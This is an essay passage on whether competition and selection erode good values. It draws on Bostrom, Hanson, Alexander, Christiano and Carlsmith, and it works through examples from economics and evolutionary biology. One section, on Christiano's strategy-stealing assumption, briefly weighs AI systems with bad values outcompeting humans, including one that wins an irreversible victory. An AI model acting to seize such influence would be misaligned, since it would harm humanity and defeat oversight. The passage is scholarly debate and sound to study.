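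In "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers stay conscious but have nothing to enjoy. Bostrom thought people value love, jokes, games, art and friendship for their own sake because these inclinations helped their ancestors reproduce, but he questioned whether the inclinations would keep helping. The fittest beings of the future might do nothing but repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. He used the term "eudaemonic agents" for beings that stay conscious and still enjoy activities for their own sake.

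### Dying out or falling behind

Eudaemonic agents could lose this competition by running out of resources and dying out. They could also lose while surviving, perhaps in undiminished numbers, if their share of the population and its wealth shrinks. Suppose they and their rivals each start with 100 units of wealth. If the eudaemonic agents double their wealth to 200 units while their rivals grow to 10,000, the eudaemonic share falls from 50% to about 2%.

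Bostrom considered both outcomes disasters because the rivals use up matter and energy that could have supported worthwhile lives. Readers who care mainly about lives that could have existed will probably agree. Someone who asks only whether anyone is worse off may see little wrong with the second outcome, since the eudaemonic agents keep what they had.

That second outcome also requires the eudaemonic agents to keep their property. Bostrom doubted that they could hold on to it forever against much more powerful neighbours, who might rob them or persuade governments to change the law. Their values, or their children's, might also change. And if a million people each want eudaemonic life to continue, each can rely on the others to sustain it, much as countries rely on one another to cut carbon dioxide emissions. Bostrom added that the losses might begin early, because agents who expect to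 be outcompeted may give up their leisure in advance.

### Why present prosperity may be temporary

In the Malthusian condition, population grows until income per head is only enough for people to survive and replace themselves. Population and income have both risen enormously over the last two centuries, which seems to refute Thomas Malthus. Bostrom attributed this to two factors that slowed population growth, and thought either could stop doing so.

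One brake is that people don't want as many children as possible. A man who did would spend his time donating to sperm banks. Evolution gave people a desire for sex and an attachment to children, which used to be enough to produce large families, but contraception has since broken the connection. If technology stood still, Bostrom expected selection to restore it eventually, for example by favouring people who dislike contraception. Culture could do so sooner. He cited the Hutterites, a religious community that opposes birth control, whose women had nine children on average in a study from 1953. (Hutterite families have since become much smaller.)

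The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander discussed a similar case in his essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014). Quiverfull, a Christian movement in favour of very large families, calculated that if 2% of the population had eight children per couple and everyone else had two, the 2% would become a majority in three generations. This is correct if all the children stay, but the movement's article also reported that 80% of very religious children leave the church as adults. At that rate, only 1.6 of each couple's eight children remain, too few to replace their parents, and the movement shrinks. In the terms of Price's equation, the loss in transmission outweighs the selection in the movement's favour.

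The other limit on how fast people reproduce is biological, since a pregnancy takes nine months and a baby needs about fifteen years to mature. Uploads would have neither delay. A copy would also begin with the same values as the original, so the copies of an upload that wanted to multiply would want to multiply too, at least at first, rather than adopt other ways of life.

Suppose the number of uploads doubles every month while their total output doubles every year. After twelve months there are 2¹² = 4,096 times as many uploads and only twice as much output. Income per head has fallen by a factor of 2,048, so an income of $50,000 has become about $24. Copying would stop sooner if uploads could no longer pay for the computers they run on. If they started by earning 64 times what it costs to run a copy, their income would fall to that cost in about six and a half months. A welfare programme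 that guaranteed every copy an income would soon go bankrupt.

Copies can work, so output might grow much faster than in the example, which assumes that output does not depend on the number of workers. Wages would probably still fall. As long as a copy earns more than its computer costs, someone can profit by making another, and each new copy competes with the others for work.

Settling other planets would only postpone the problem. Even if settlers spread in every direction at the speed of light, the volume they reach would grow with the cube of the time, so it would become eight times larger between the 1,000th year and the 2,000th. A population that doubled only once a century would become 1,024 times larger in that period, leaving each member with 1/128 of the resources each had at the start of it. Bostrom's argument about growth is therefore hard to dispute if nobody limits copying.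 Whether anyone could limit copying everywhere is a separate, political question.

### Could art and play survive as signals?

Poverty does not necessarily end play. Bostrom pointed out that people in the Pleistocene danced and joked, and that many animals also do things with no obvious practical use. Biologists often explain such behaviour as a signal that is hard to fake. Only a healthy peacock can carry the burden of a large tail, so a peahen can judge his health by it. If humour and music also display the quality of a mind, competition might preserve them.

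Bostrom gave several reasons not to rely on displays to preserve what people value. Many displays in nature serve to attract mates, which uploaded minds would not need. Uploads may also be able to prove their qualities with fewer resources. A bank deciding on a loan looks at the customer's accounts, not his Rolex, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would make many other displays unnecessary. Some extravagant displays also have little value in themselves. At the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl people in the American Northwest, rival chiefs publicly destroyed great quantities of wealth. Future beings might also use signals with little value, closer to a toad's croak than a nightingale's song.

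The point about auditors is the most damaging, because it applies to every display meant to prove something. But auditors can be bribed or mistaken, and play may have uses other than display, such as helping people learn, invent things and trust each other. So Bostrom's replies weaken the hope that play will survive as a signal, but they do not make it likely that play will disappear.

### Racing to the stars

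The economist Robin Hanson studied a competition in which the prize has no owner yet. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, wanted to know what a region of space would look like long after settlers had passed through it, partly to explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens. In his model, ships that he calls seeds land at "oases" such as stars, build colonies there, and launch more seeds. The conclusions depend on these assumptions:

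- Nobody can enforce ownership of an empty oasis, so it belongs to whoever lands first.
- Colonists have varied or changeable values, and each colony is free to act on its own.
- Technology has stopped improving.
- The expansion has lasted long enough for selection to decide who is at the front.

The number of new colonies that each colony at the front founds is the number of seeds it launches times the fraction that survive the journey. Suppose that one seed in 100 survives. A colony that waits until it has 1,000 seeds founds ten new colonies. A colony that launches as soon as it has 100 seeds founds only one, but its descendants reach every new star sooner. As long as colonies at the front found more than one successor on average, a colony can pull ahead by launching fewer seeds sooner. The front therefore settles at the speed where each colony founds one successor on average and the rest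 of its seeds die on the way.

Colonists at the front of space settlement would end up valuing whatever keeps them there. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls such values locust-like. Most of the settled universe would lie far behind the front, but colonists who fell behind and kept their ancestors' preferences would hurry to catch up instead of staying to build lasting civilisations.

The title of Hanson's paper suggests more destruction than the model predicts. Hanson compared the settlers to a wildfire that burns the kindling while "leaving slow-burning trunks mostly untouched". The settlers use up whatever supports rapid growth and ignore projects that take too long to produce benefits, which he thought might include collecting most of a star's light. Slower settlers with different values could arrive later and live on what remained. Hanson said that leaving out these later waves was perhaps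 the most serious gap in his analysis.

In 1998 the computer engineer Wei Dai doubted that the race would affect so much of space. He suggested that competing regions would concentrate their resources on their borders and leave their interiors relatively untouched. Hanson replied on a mailing list, in *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), that the interiors probably wouldn't stay untouched for long, but that someone would have to work out a model to see. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that the settlers in Hanson's model travel short distances, so they go through many generations. If ships travelled much farther in each journey, there would be few generations at the front, and selection would have less opportunity to change the settlers' values.

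Hanson's later writing shows how much depends on the assumption that colonies act separately. Hanson (2003) wrote in a mailing-list post that nobody can take over evolution in the long run without unified control of the universe. Hanson (2008) put this less absolutely, saying that our descendants' behaviour at the frontier will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial period.

### Alexander's fish farms

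Alexander's "Meditations on Moloch" applied this kind of reasoning to ordinary life. The title refers to the god of child sacrifice, whom Allen Ginsberg had used in a poem as an image of modern civilisation. Alexander used the name for any competition that leads people to destroy something they all value, although none of them wants that result.

One of his examples comes from *The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017), a repost of an essay he wrote about five years earlier. A thousand identical fish farms share a lake, and each earns $1,000 a month before any losses from pollution. Each farm's waste lowers the profit of every farm, including its own, by $1 a month, so if all thousand pollute, they earn nothing. A filter that removes a farm's waste costs $300 a month. If n farms have no filter, each of them earns 1,000 − n dollars a month, and each farm with a filter earns 700 − n.

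| Farms without a filter | Monthly profit without a filter | Monthly profit with a filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $700 |
| 1 | $999 | $699 |
| 400 | $600 | $300 |
| 700 | $300 | $0 |
| 1,000 | $0 | – |

A farmer who disconnects his filter saves $300 and loses $1 through his own pollution, so he gains $299 whatever the others do. The other 999 farms lose $1 each, so the farms together lose $700. Once 400 farmers have disconnected, even they earn less than the $700 each earned when everyone used a filter. A voluntary agreement fails because each farmer does best if everyone else signs and he doesn't. Alexander's solution is for one farmer to declare himself King of the Lake and force everyone to use a filter.

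The two departments with their polluting projects faced the same choice, but here each farm becomes less able to afford its filter as others disconnect theirs. Once more than 700 farms have disconnected, a farm that keeps its filter loses money every month. An owner who cares about the lake then has to disconnect too or go bankrupt, and the lake loses a filter in either case.

Alexander thought that in many competitions, when someone finds a way to get ahead by sacrificing something valuable, the others have to make the same sacrifice or lose. Afterwards they are roughly level again, but what they sacrificed is gone. He imagined rats that arrive on an island full of food and spend their spare time making art. They multiply until the island can support no more of them. One sect then gives up art to spend more time looking for food, and slightly fewer of its members die in each generation,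 until eventually no rats make art.

Human life has mostly not gone this way, and Alexander gave four reasons. The first is spare resources. When a dead whale sinks to the bottom of the sea, the first animals to find it have more food than they need, until others arrive and multiply. He thought that people today live in a similar period of plenty, in which they can pursue art, philosophy and love without losing to rivals who do without them. The second is physical limits. Even a cruel slave owner has to let his slaves eat and sleep. The third is that firms need customers and workers. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia cannot let its coffee or its wages get too bad, but if a machine could pick the beans more cheaply, the owner would no longer need to please the pickers. The fourth, and the only one Alexander called a "good reason", is coordination through laws and customs. He thought that new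 technology would weaken the first three protections, and that people's power to coordinate would then fall far short of what was needed and be useless against a superintelligent machine.

His claim about spare resources needs a qualification, because most people in history lived much closer to subsistence than people in rich countries do now, and they still sang, told stories and fell in love. For competition to remove a trait, some rivals must also lack it and do better without it. Ordinary humans cannot delete their capacity for love, and a village that gave up singing might have gained nothing from the extra hours of work. Uploads that could edit their own minds might try millions of such changes. The danger Alexander and Bostrom describe therefore comes mainly from scarcity combined with the ability to change minds easily, which people have not yet had.

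Competition is also often less severe than on the rats' island. In Alchian's account, firms had to make a profit to survive, but not the largest possible one, so an owner with some margin can afford to be decent. That margin shrinks when rivals can easily enter the market and copy each other's cost savings.

Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, largely shared Alexander's view of the present. He called it an "age of spandrels", after the biologists' term for features that arise as by-products of others, because art, science and social norms mostly don't help people outbreed each other. As a result, the future now depends unusually heavily on human quirks. Hanson calls the same period the "dream time". If a Malthusian future arrives, Tomasik expects concern for the powerless to fade but cooperation between powerful agents to continue, because it benefits them.

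But Tomasik did not think that ending competition would end suffering. A unified civilisation might simulate evolving animals and their misery, or build minds that learn through something like pain. He preferred a future without Darwinian competition, with reservations. He was also wary of predicting dramatic changes from theory alone, because it is often easy to find convincing arguments for contradictory conclusions.

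### Hanson on the lives of copied minds

Alexander called a world of competing, self-editing copies "Robin Hanson's nightmare", then admitted that Hanson doesn't call it a nightmare. Hanson had been predicting since 1994 that copying would drive the wages of uploads down to about subsistence. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he described such a society of emulated brains, or "ems", in detail. Most ems are copies of a few hundred unusually productive people, and they spend most of their waking hours at work. Hanson thinks their lives could still be well worth living.

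Hanson argues in part that an em can be poor without suffering most of what makes human poverty terrible. It never has to be hungry, cold or ill, and pleasant virtual surroundings cost little compared with running the mind that enjoys them. Employers would also prefer to copy people who are good at their jobs, and many such people like working. Hanson has also argued that nearly all our ancestors were poor by modern standards, yet few people think it would have been better if those ancestors had never lived.

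His comparison with human poverty can mislead in both directions. Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017) reports that people surveyed while living in poverty do not share some outsiders' romantic view of it. But someone can be dissatisfied with a life and still be glad to have it, and the surveys cover people whose poverty exposes them to hunger and disease.

Rayo and Becker's account of happiness, in which only differences in feeling guide behaviour, poses a greater difficulty for Hanson. If that is right, eager interest and constant dread might produce equally good work, and competition would not favour the happier ems. Hanson's argument depends on contented workers being more productive, which is plausible for humans doing creative work. But employers who could edit minds and test thousands of versions might find that a less pleasant state of mind works slightly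 better.

Even if every em has a life worth living, people will disagree about whether the change is an improvement. Suppose a trillion ems with a welfare of 1 each replace a billion people with a welfare of 50 each. Total welfare becomes twenty times larger, while the average falls to a fiftieth. The philosopher Derek Parfit used the name "repugnant conclusion" for the claim that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Hanson is less troubled by this than most people are. He also expects ems to make many short-lived copies of themselves to do a single task. How bad this would be depends partly on whether the end of such a copy is a death or more like forgetting an afternoon.

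Hanson's defence applies to whole human minds, which can be tired or proud of their work. It doesn't answer Bostrom's fear that separate modules will outcompete whole minds. Hanson thought the age of em might last only one or two calendar years before something else replaced it.

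## Whether good values are at a disadvantage in competition

Bostrom and Alexander feared that people who spend time or money on what they love will lose to rivals who spend everything on getting ahead. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who later became known for AI safety research, questioned this in his essay "Why might the future be good?" (2013). He thought that people with good values could postpone that spending and compete as hard as anyone in the meantime. His median expectation was a future much more altruistic than the present.

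### Selection for patience

Suppose one person wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of himself. Christiano pointed out that the first should gather resources too, or join others in stopping the second's expansion, before she starts making people happy. Otherwise the second could take over everything. Anyone who cares about the distant future has reason to survive, acquire resources and guard against attack, whatever they want that future to contain.

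People differ in how much they care about the distant future, and Christiano thought selection would act on this difference. Patient investors end up richer than impatient ones. People who care what government will be like in a hundred years will use their political influence to shape that future rather than to win today. He concluded that selection favours patience rather than selfishness, and that people's wishes about their own lives will gradually lose influence to wishes about the long run.

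History has not looked much like this, and Christiano offered two explanations. Animals, including humans most of the time, follow drives and habits rather than working backwards from a distant goal, so the ones that multiply are those whose drives happen to make them multiply. People also cannot pass on their values intact. Children are "very lossy copies" of their parents, and to grow, a foundation has to hire staff, whose values slowly move its values back toward those of the general population. Christiano thought that machines that can plan ahead and determine their successors' values might remove both obstacles.

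But patient people can have any values, including cruel ones, so the argument makes the future depend on what they want. Christiano guessed that people's long-term wishes resemble the moral views they profess. He expected a bargain among people to be, by his own values, perhaps ten times worse than getting everything he wanted, but probably not a thousand times worse. He admitted that his evidence came mostly from academics and intellectuals. Religious zealots and founders of dynasties can also have strong wishes about the distant future, so his guess seems much less secure than the argument about patience.

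One reader commented that three more things would have to go right. Humans would have to build agents that plan ahead and keep their values before much more evolution took place, and give those agents altruistic values while humans still had such values themselves. The agents would then have to survive among rivals that neither plan far ahead nor keep their values. Christiano agreed that values might change in important ways during a transition to machine intelligence and that he had not addressed this. He thought people would probably manage the transition (he put the chance between 50% and 90%), because they all want the same outcome and nobody has yet found an obstacle that is clearly too hard. He also thought that a rival unable to reason about the future would lose in the long run, unless it first won an irreversible victory, such as by killing everyone else. This is a large exception,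 because a short-sighted rival would need only one such victory.

### When patient investors end up with everything

Christiano's remark about investors has a precise counterpart in economics. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, describe a model in which investors live forever and trade claims on a single good. Markets are complete, which means that people can buy a security that pays out in any event they care to bet on. Each investor has a discount factor β, the weight she gives to next year's satisfaction relative to this year's, and her own beliefs about how likely each event is. Her chances in the long run depend on a survival index:

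survival index = log β − D

D measures how far an investor's beliefs are from the true probabilities, and is zero if the beliefs are correct. An investor whose index is lower than another's eventually consumes a vanishing share of the total. So if everyone's beliefs are equally accurate, the most patient investor ends up with everything. Attitudes to risk make no difference in this model.

Suppose Ann has a discount factor of 0.96 and Bob has one of 0.95, both have correct beliefs, and they consume the same amount in the first year. If the value of an extra pound is inversely proportional to consumption (logarithmic utility), they will trade until the ratio of Ann's consumption to Bob's grows by a factor of 0.96 ÷ 0.95 each year. After 100 years Ann consumes about 2.85 times as much as Bob, and after 500 years about 188 times as much.

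Ann's patience can also make up for a mistaken belief. When the events are tosses of a fair coin and Bob knows this, Ann still wins in the long run if she believes that heads comes up 57% of the time, but loses if she believes 58%. So a patient trader can end up with everything in the market despite having false beliefs.

The result is less reliable when markets are incomplete, as real ones are. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), Blume and Easley show that survival may then depend on other features of people's preferences. In *The Market Organism* (2006), they give an example they call the most compelling, in which an investor who is far too optimistic about an asset saves too much and comes to dominate. Her optimism can keep the asset's price so high that better-informed people reasonably prefer to consume more now. They can't profit from her error because no security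 lets them bet against it. Coury finds that in incomplete markets some false beliefs survive whatever people's discount factors are.

Economic growth can also overturn the result. Suppose total consumption grows by 2% a year and Ann gets tired of luxury faster than Bob. When their own consumption doubles, an extra pound is worth a quarter as much to Ann as before, and half as much to Bob. Ann then has less reason to save for a future in which she will be rich anyway. Bob eventually consumes nearly everything, according to Blume and Easley's adjusted index for growing economies, even though he is less patient than Ann.

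Real investors also die and leave their money to heirs who may be less patient, and governments can tax the inheritance. American law requires most private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets each year, which limits how much they can save for later. These complications make it unlikely that patience alone determines which investors end up richest, though they don't show that impatient investors have the advantage.

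### Copying a rival's strategy

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Christiano stated a more general version of the idea that good values need not be a handicap. The assumption is that for any strategy an AI with bad values could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would win them about as much flexible influence, meaning influence they could later use for whatever they decide is good.

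The name comes from a proof about certain two-player games, such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never hurts. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move and then follow the same strategy as if she were playing second. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy. The proof depends on both players having the same moves available and the same way of winning. Outside games, the assumption needs a number of conditions:

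- The same resources are useful for good and bad purposes.
- People with good values can recognise an effective strategy and carry it out, which may require AI systems as capable as their rivals' systems and just as easy to direct.
- The strategy does not require them to do things that their values forbid, or to destroy what they care about.
- They choose to compete for long-run influence instead of spending their resources or giving them away.

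If the conditions hold, people with good values who start with 70% of the resources should keep about 70% of the influence. This would be a good outcome only if nobody else could ruin their share, and a small group with a sufficiently destructive weapon might be able to.

In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai doubted that humans could satisfy the second condition. He argued that people make many mistakes about how to get what they really want, and that an AI that respects those mistakes will do worse than one that plans without such limits. He added that people cannot copy a strategy they don't understand. Christiano answered that the AI need not follow naive instructions, such as a request to start a car company because car companies are profitable. Its user could ask it to acquire flexible influence and make sure she stays in control of it.

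The two also disagreed about people who care too little about the long run. Christiano thought such short-sightedness would give AI systems with bad values a one-time advantage, without changing how the competition works afterwards. Dai replied that a one-time loss could still be a large share of the future's potential value. Christiano granted that people might hand their resources to a badly designed AI because it seemed a good idea at the time, and said this failure probably belonged in his post.

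### Disadvantages that no agreement can remove

Joe Carlsmith discussed the same question in "Can goodness compete?", a public talk in San Francisco in July 2025. He first separated it from whether humans can compete as workers. For example, when parents hire a guard for their children, the guard does the work, but the parents' values direct it and the children benefit. Carlsmith is sure that machines will eventually do almost all work more efficiently than people. He thinks this leaves open whether human values could still direct the machines, and whether those values would then be a handicap in competition.

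Carlsmith distinguished two ways in which competition can destroy good things, and complained that Alexander's "Meditations on Moloch" did not separate them clearly enough. One is negative-sum competition, which leaves every competitor worse off than under some arrangement they could have agreed on. The usual example is an arms race, where both countries would prefer smaller arsenals and more money for other things. The solution is an agreement that each side can trust the other to keep. Such agreements are often hard to reach, but nobody favours the waste, and Carlsmith is fairly hopeful that better technology will make them easier.

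The other possibility is that one competitor's values give it an advantage and it is content with the result. Alexander's examples include both cases. His fish farmers would all gain from a rule that everyone must use a filter. But if the rats that give up art don't miss it, an agreement to keep making art would not benefit them.

Carlsmith's main example is a being with locust-like values, which wants only to grow and to consume resources as fast as possible. He contrasts it with a machine that wants to turn everything into paperclips, a standard example of an AI with worthless goals. Suppose that burning a galaxy for fuel would let a settler reach the next one 1% faster. The paperclip-maker would rather not do this, because it wants the galaxy for paperclips, so it would promise not to burn galaxies if others made the same promise. The locust-like being has no reason to agree, because it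 wants to burn them.

A locust might still accept a border if a war would leave it with less to consume. But such an agreement would not stop it from consuming what is on its own side or racing for unclaimed territory.

A competitor that spends nothing on its own enjoyment could gain a large advantage. Ann, who has logarithmic utility, spends 4% of her wealth each year on things she enjoys. A rival that started with the same wealth, earned the same returns and reinvested everything would be about 59 times as rich as Ann after 100 years. Christiano's patient altruist could match the rival only by postponing all her spending until the competition ends, so if it never ends, she never does any good.

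Carlsmith listed several other reasons why good values might be a disadvantage:

- People with moral constraints refuse to lie, cheat or steal, while their rivals may not.
- The most effective methods may themselves involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny. Liberal societies have competed well for about a century, but Carlsmith thinks this is a small sample of the political systems that are possible.
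- Good agents may need to protect frail biological humans, which gives their enemies an easy target.
- An agent that doesn't mind if its successors have different values saves the cost of preventing the change.
- Some bad values may be easier to persuade people of than good ones.
- Agents that act hastily may beat those that stop to think, even if they are making mistakes by their own standards.

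A member of the audience objected that many of these reasons could also put bad agents at a disadvantage. A fanatic, for example, may have rules he will not break or dependants to protect. Carlsmith conceded that he had made his argument easier by choosing, from all possible values, the ones that would beat good values. Few real competitors may resemble a locust. Honesty can also help an agent compete, because people are more willing to trade with someone they trust, so the benefits of a moral constraint may offset its disadvantages.

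Another listener pointed out that real competitors would probably be only partly locust-like. Carlsmith answered that competition might still make them more locust-like. A firm or government that begins to value growth for its own sake may gain on one that wants growth only as a means, and he thought such pressures might already exist.

### How bad a world of locusts would be

Carlsmith doubted that such a world would be as empty as the word "locust" suggests, and said he regretted using it. Locusts that cross space have to build spaceships, solve new problems and fight intelligent rivals, so they would probably be highly intelligent and keep learning. If every mind that can model itself and its surroundings is conscious, they would be too. Nobody knows whether that is true, and Bostrom's fear of an uninhabited society depends on the same question.

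Carlsmith was less hopeful about other goods. Pleasure might be connected with getting what one wants, but he found this harder to believe. Some people think whatever works well is beautiful, but he did not consider missiles very beautiful. He also shared Tomasik's doubt that the strong would be kind to the weak. But he suggested that a world of locusts might resemble a changing ecosystem more than endless copies of one efficient design. People might then feel about it much as they feel about nature today, though not everyone is enthusiastic about nature. He concluded that unlimited competition could plausibly be very bad, and that the best futures would probably require limits on it, despite the dangers of giving anyone the power to impose them.

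How far locusts could spread depends partly on whether attack or defence is easier in space. A reader of Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence is easier at perhaps 80%, and estimated that ignoring locusts would lose about 20% of the future's expected value. That estimate assumes that everything is lost if attack is easier and nothing is lost otherwise. Carlsmith has often met people who are confident that defence will be easier, and their confidence surprises him.

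Defence also protects only what somebody already holds. The same reader named a race to launch space probes as a separate danger, because it would put people who want to reflect before launching at a disadvantage. A head start might matter more than speed. If good settlers leave a million years before locusts that travel 1% faster, the locusts need about 100 million years to catch up. If both already travel at nearly the speed of light, the locusts gain hardly any speed by burning more fuel.

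### Must money-maximisers own the market?

A more familiar version of the worry is that people who care only about money will eventually own everything, so everyone else may as well imitate them. Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, argued against this in his essay "Evolution and Freedom". He first argued that even if a cause is hopeless, that is no reason to give up the values behind it.

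Demski also doubted that markets produce money-maximisers. Selection often produces agents that want something correlated with success, such as sex in Bostrom's example, instead of success itself. In economic theory, a firm makes the most profit by producing until one more unit would cost as much as it brings in. Demski noted that real companies almost always set prices by adding a fixed margin to their costs instead, partly because they don't know how demand will respond to prices.

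Like Alchian, he thought a firm can survive without making the largest possible profit, and he added that it can last indefinitely if it merely breaks even. He cited the world's airlines, which made total net profits of $36 billion between 1945 and the end of the century, or 0.8% of their revenues, and then lost $49 billion in the following decade. A firm that makes no profit can still serve its customers and pay its staff. The airlines' losses support his point less well than their small profits do, because somebody had to keep supplying the money.

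Blume and Easley report a result by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner that goes further than Demski did. In an uncertain world, a firm that maximises the expected value of its dividends will almost certainly fail eventually, because it pays out money that a more cautious firm would keep in reserve. Some firms that follow other rules have a chance of surviving forever. If new firms are varied enough, after a long time nearly all the survivors will be firms that did not maximise profits.

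These arguments show that firms with other aims can survive, but not that they will keep their share of the economy. A restaurant that breaks even every year may last for a century while a rival that reinvests its profits opens a thousand branches. Demski answers that growing markets also make room for new ways of earning a living, much as one species of finch that reached the Galapagos gave rise to many. He thinks this effect has so far been stronger than the pressure toward a single efficient way of doing things.

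Demski's last argument is that competitors help decide what success requires. Trees create forests, in which other species can live. Peahens prefer large tails, so a clumsy tail becomes an advantage for peacocks. Markets reward whatever buyers want, so musicians will prosper if buyers want music. Demski sees some freedom in this, since people who cannot escape competition can still influence what it favours.

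But in a market, that influence depends on having money, as Okun's complaint about pets and children illustrates. Carlsmith raised the same difficulty when a listener suggested that markets reward goodness by serving people's preferences. He imagined unconscious machines, one that wants staples and another that wants paperclips, trading and building factories. Their market might work perfectly by the standards of the first welfare theorem, although it would contain nobody whose life could go well or badly.

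## When competition produces cooperation

Carlsmith's machines could trade indefinitely without caring about each other. Most people do care about their families and friends, and sometimes about strangers, but optimists and pessimists disagree about why. Alexander thought that people can pursue love and art largely because they live in a time of plenty, which suggests that harder competition would remove them. Another explanation is that competition produced kindness, because kind people did better than their rivals. Biologists and game theorists have found several ways this can happen and can state the conditions fairly exactly.

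### Helping relatives

In 1964 the English biologist William Hamilton explained how selection can favour an animal that damages its own prospects to help another. A gene that causes the helping can still spread if the animals that benefit often carry the same gene. Hamilton's rule, as Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013) give it in *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, is that helping can spread when

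rb > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper loses by helping, and b is the number of extra offspring gained by those it helps. The relatedness r measures how much more the helper and those it helps share genes than two random members of the population do. It is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings and 1/8 for first cousins.

Suppose a ground squirrel sees a hawk and gives an alarm call. Because the call attracts the hawk's attention, she has 0.2 fewer offspring on average, but the squirrels around her have 0.6 more in total. If they are her full sisters, rb is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, which is more than 0.2, so calling spreads. If they are half-sisters, rb is only 0.15, and squirrels that keep quiet leave more copies of their genes. These figures are invented, but the zoologist Paul Sherman found in 1977 that female ground squirrels were more likely to call when they had relatives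 living nearby.

The cells of one body are normally genetically identical, so r is 1 and selection favors helping whenever the benefit is larger than the cost. This is why a liver cell can give up having descendants. Between strangers r is about zero, so no benefit to the stranger makes up for even a small cost to the helper. Kinship therefore explains parents' love for their children much better than it explains the return of a stranger's wallet.

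### Helping those who can repay it

Unrelated individuals can still gain from helping each other if they meet repeatedly. Game theorists study this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, the players are in the same position as Frank's two employees competing for promotion, so self-interested players both defect and get 1 point.

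Now suppose that after each round there is a chance w that the same two players will meet again. A player can then use tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and afterwards copying the other player's previous move. This simple strategy won two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980.

To see when tit-for-tat can withstand invasion, imagine that everyone uses it except one newcomer. Tit-for-tat responds only to the newcomer's previous move, so the newcomer has just three plans worth considering. He can always cooperate, always defect, or alternate between defecting and cooperating. If he always cooperates, he does exactly as well as everyone else. The other cases need some algebra, using the fact that 1 + w + w² + … = 1/(1 − w):

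1. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate in every round, so each expects a total of 3/(1 − w).
2. A newcomer who always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, or 5 + w/(1 − w) in total. This is no better than 3/(1 − w) if 5(1 − w) + w ≤ 3, which means that w is at least 1/2.
3. A newcomer who alternates gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, or 5/(1 − w²) in total. Since 1 − w² = (1 − w)(1 + w), this is no better than 3/(1 − w) if 5 ≤ 3(1 + w), which means that w is at least 2/3.

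So tit-for-tat withstands every alternative when the chance of another round is at least two thirds, that is, when pairs play at least three rounds on average. At exactly two thirds, tit-for-tat players and a player who alternates between defecting and cooperating each expect 9 points, while a player who always defects expects 7.

Universal defection is stable too. If w is 0.9, defectors earn 10 points each when they meet, while a lone tit-for-tat player among them earns only 9. But two tit-for-tat players earn 30 each when they meet, so a small group of them can invade if more than one in 21 of their matches is with each other.

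Cooperation can also break down. When there are no defectors around, players who always cooperate do as well as tit-for-tat players, so their numbers may grow by chance until a defector can exploit them. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, they can go on punishing each other indefinitely, so more forgiving versions of the strategy often do better when mistakes are common.

The players' cooperation need not help anybody else. Two petrol stations may cooperate by keeping prices high, at their customers' expense, because each knows the other would match a price cut. The argument also applies only to those who can return a favour or punish a betrayal, which very weak people and most animals cannot do.

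### Competition between groups

Groups with many helpful members may also outgrow groups with few. Suppose that two groups have 100 members each, with 80 altruists in group A and 20 in group B. Each member leaves one offspring plus twice the share of altruists in their group, except that helping reduces an altruist's total by 0.2. In group A, for example, altruists leave 2.4 offspring each and the others leave 2.6.

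| | Altruists' offspring | Others' offspring | Altruists' share before | Altruists' share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 192 | 52 | 80% | 78.7% |
| Group B | 24 | 112 | 20% | 17.6% |
| Both groups | 216 | 164 | 50% | 56.8% |

Altruists' share falls within each group but rises in the population as a whole, because the group with most of the altruists grows much faster. Hamilton's rule gives the same result if r is the share of variation in altruism that lies between the groups, here 0.36. Each altruist provides a total benefit of 2, so rb is 0.72, which exceeds the cost of 0.2.

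The gain lasts only if altruists keep ending up in groups together. If the groups stay separate, group A soon makes up almost the whole population, and altruists slowly disappear from it. If everyone is mixed evenly into new groups, the altruists' share falls from 56.8% to 54.4% in the next generation.

Muir and colleagues write that this kind of selection is strongest when groups are small, their members are closely related, few individuals move between groups, and a group that fails leaves no survivors to breed elsewhere. Most biologists think these conditions rarely occur together in nature. *Ronald Fisher and group selection* describes how biologists before the mid-1960s often explained behaviour by the "good of the group", until writers such as Williams developed theories centred on genes.

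Human groups can also punish members who don't help. If the altruists' neighbours in the table had 0.3 fewer offspring as punishment for not helping, the altruists' share would grow within each group as well. Such punishment would answer Vanberg's objection to Hayek, although punishing others also puts the punisher at a disadvantage.

### Muir's caged hens

Breeders can deliberately create the conditions for group selection. In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, the poultry geneticist William Muir (1996) described an experiment that began in 1982 with White Leghorns, an egg-laying breed. Hens kept together often peck and sometimes kill each other, and farmers commonly trim their beaks to limit the damage. Muir caged hens with the same father together, then either bred from the whole family or rejected all of it. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to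 improve welfare* gives the group size as nine hens to a cage. For comparison, Muir kept an unselected line of hens, one to a cage.

| | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per year | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average survival in a year | 169 days | 348 days |
| Eggs laid per 100 hen-days | 52 | 68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

By the sixth generation, hens in shared cages died no more often than hens that lived alone, 9.1% of which died in a year. Egg production rose mainly because the hens lived longer. Survival roughly doubled, while the rate of laying rose by less than a third. Most of the improvement in survival had come by the third generation, which surprised Muir.

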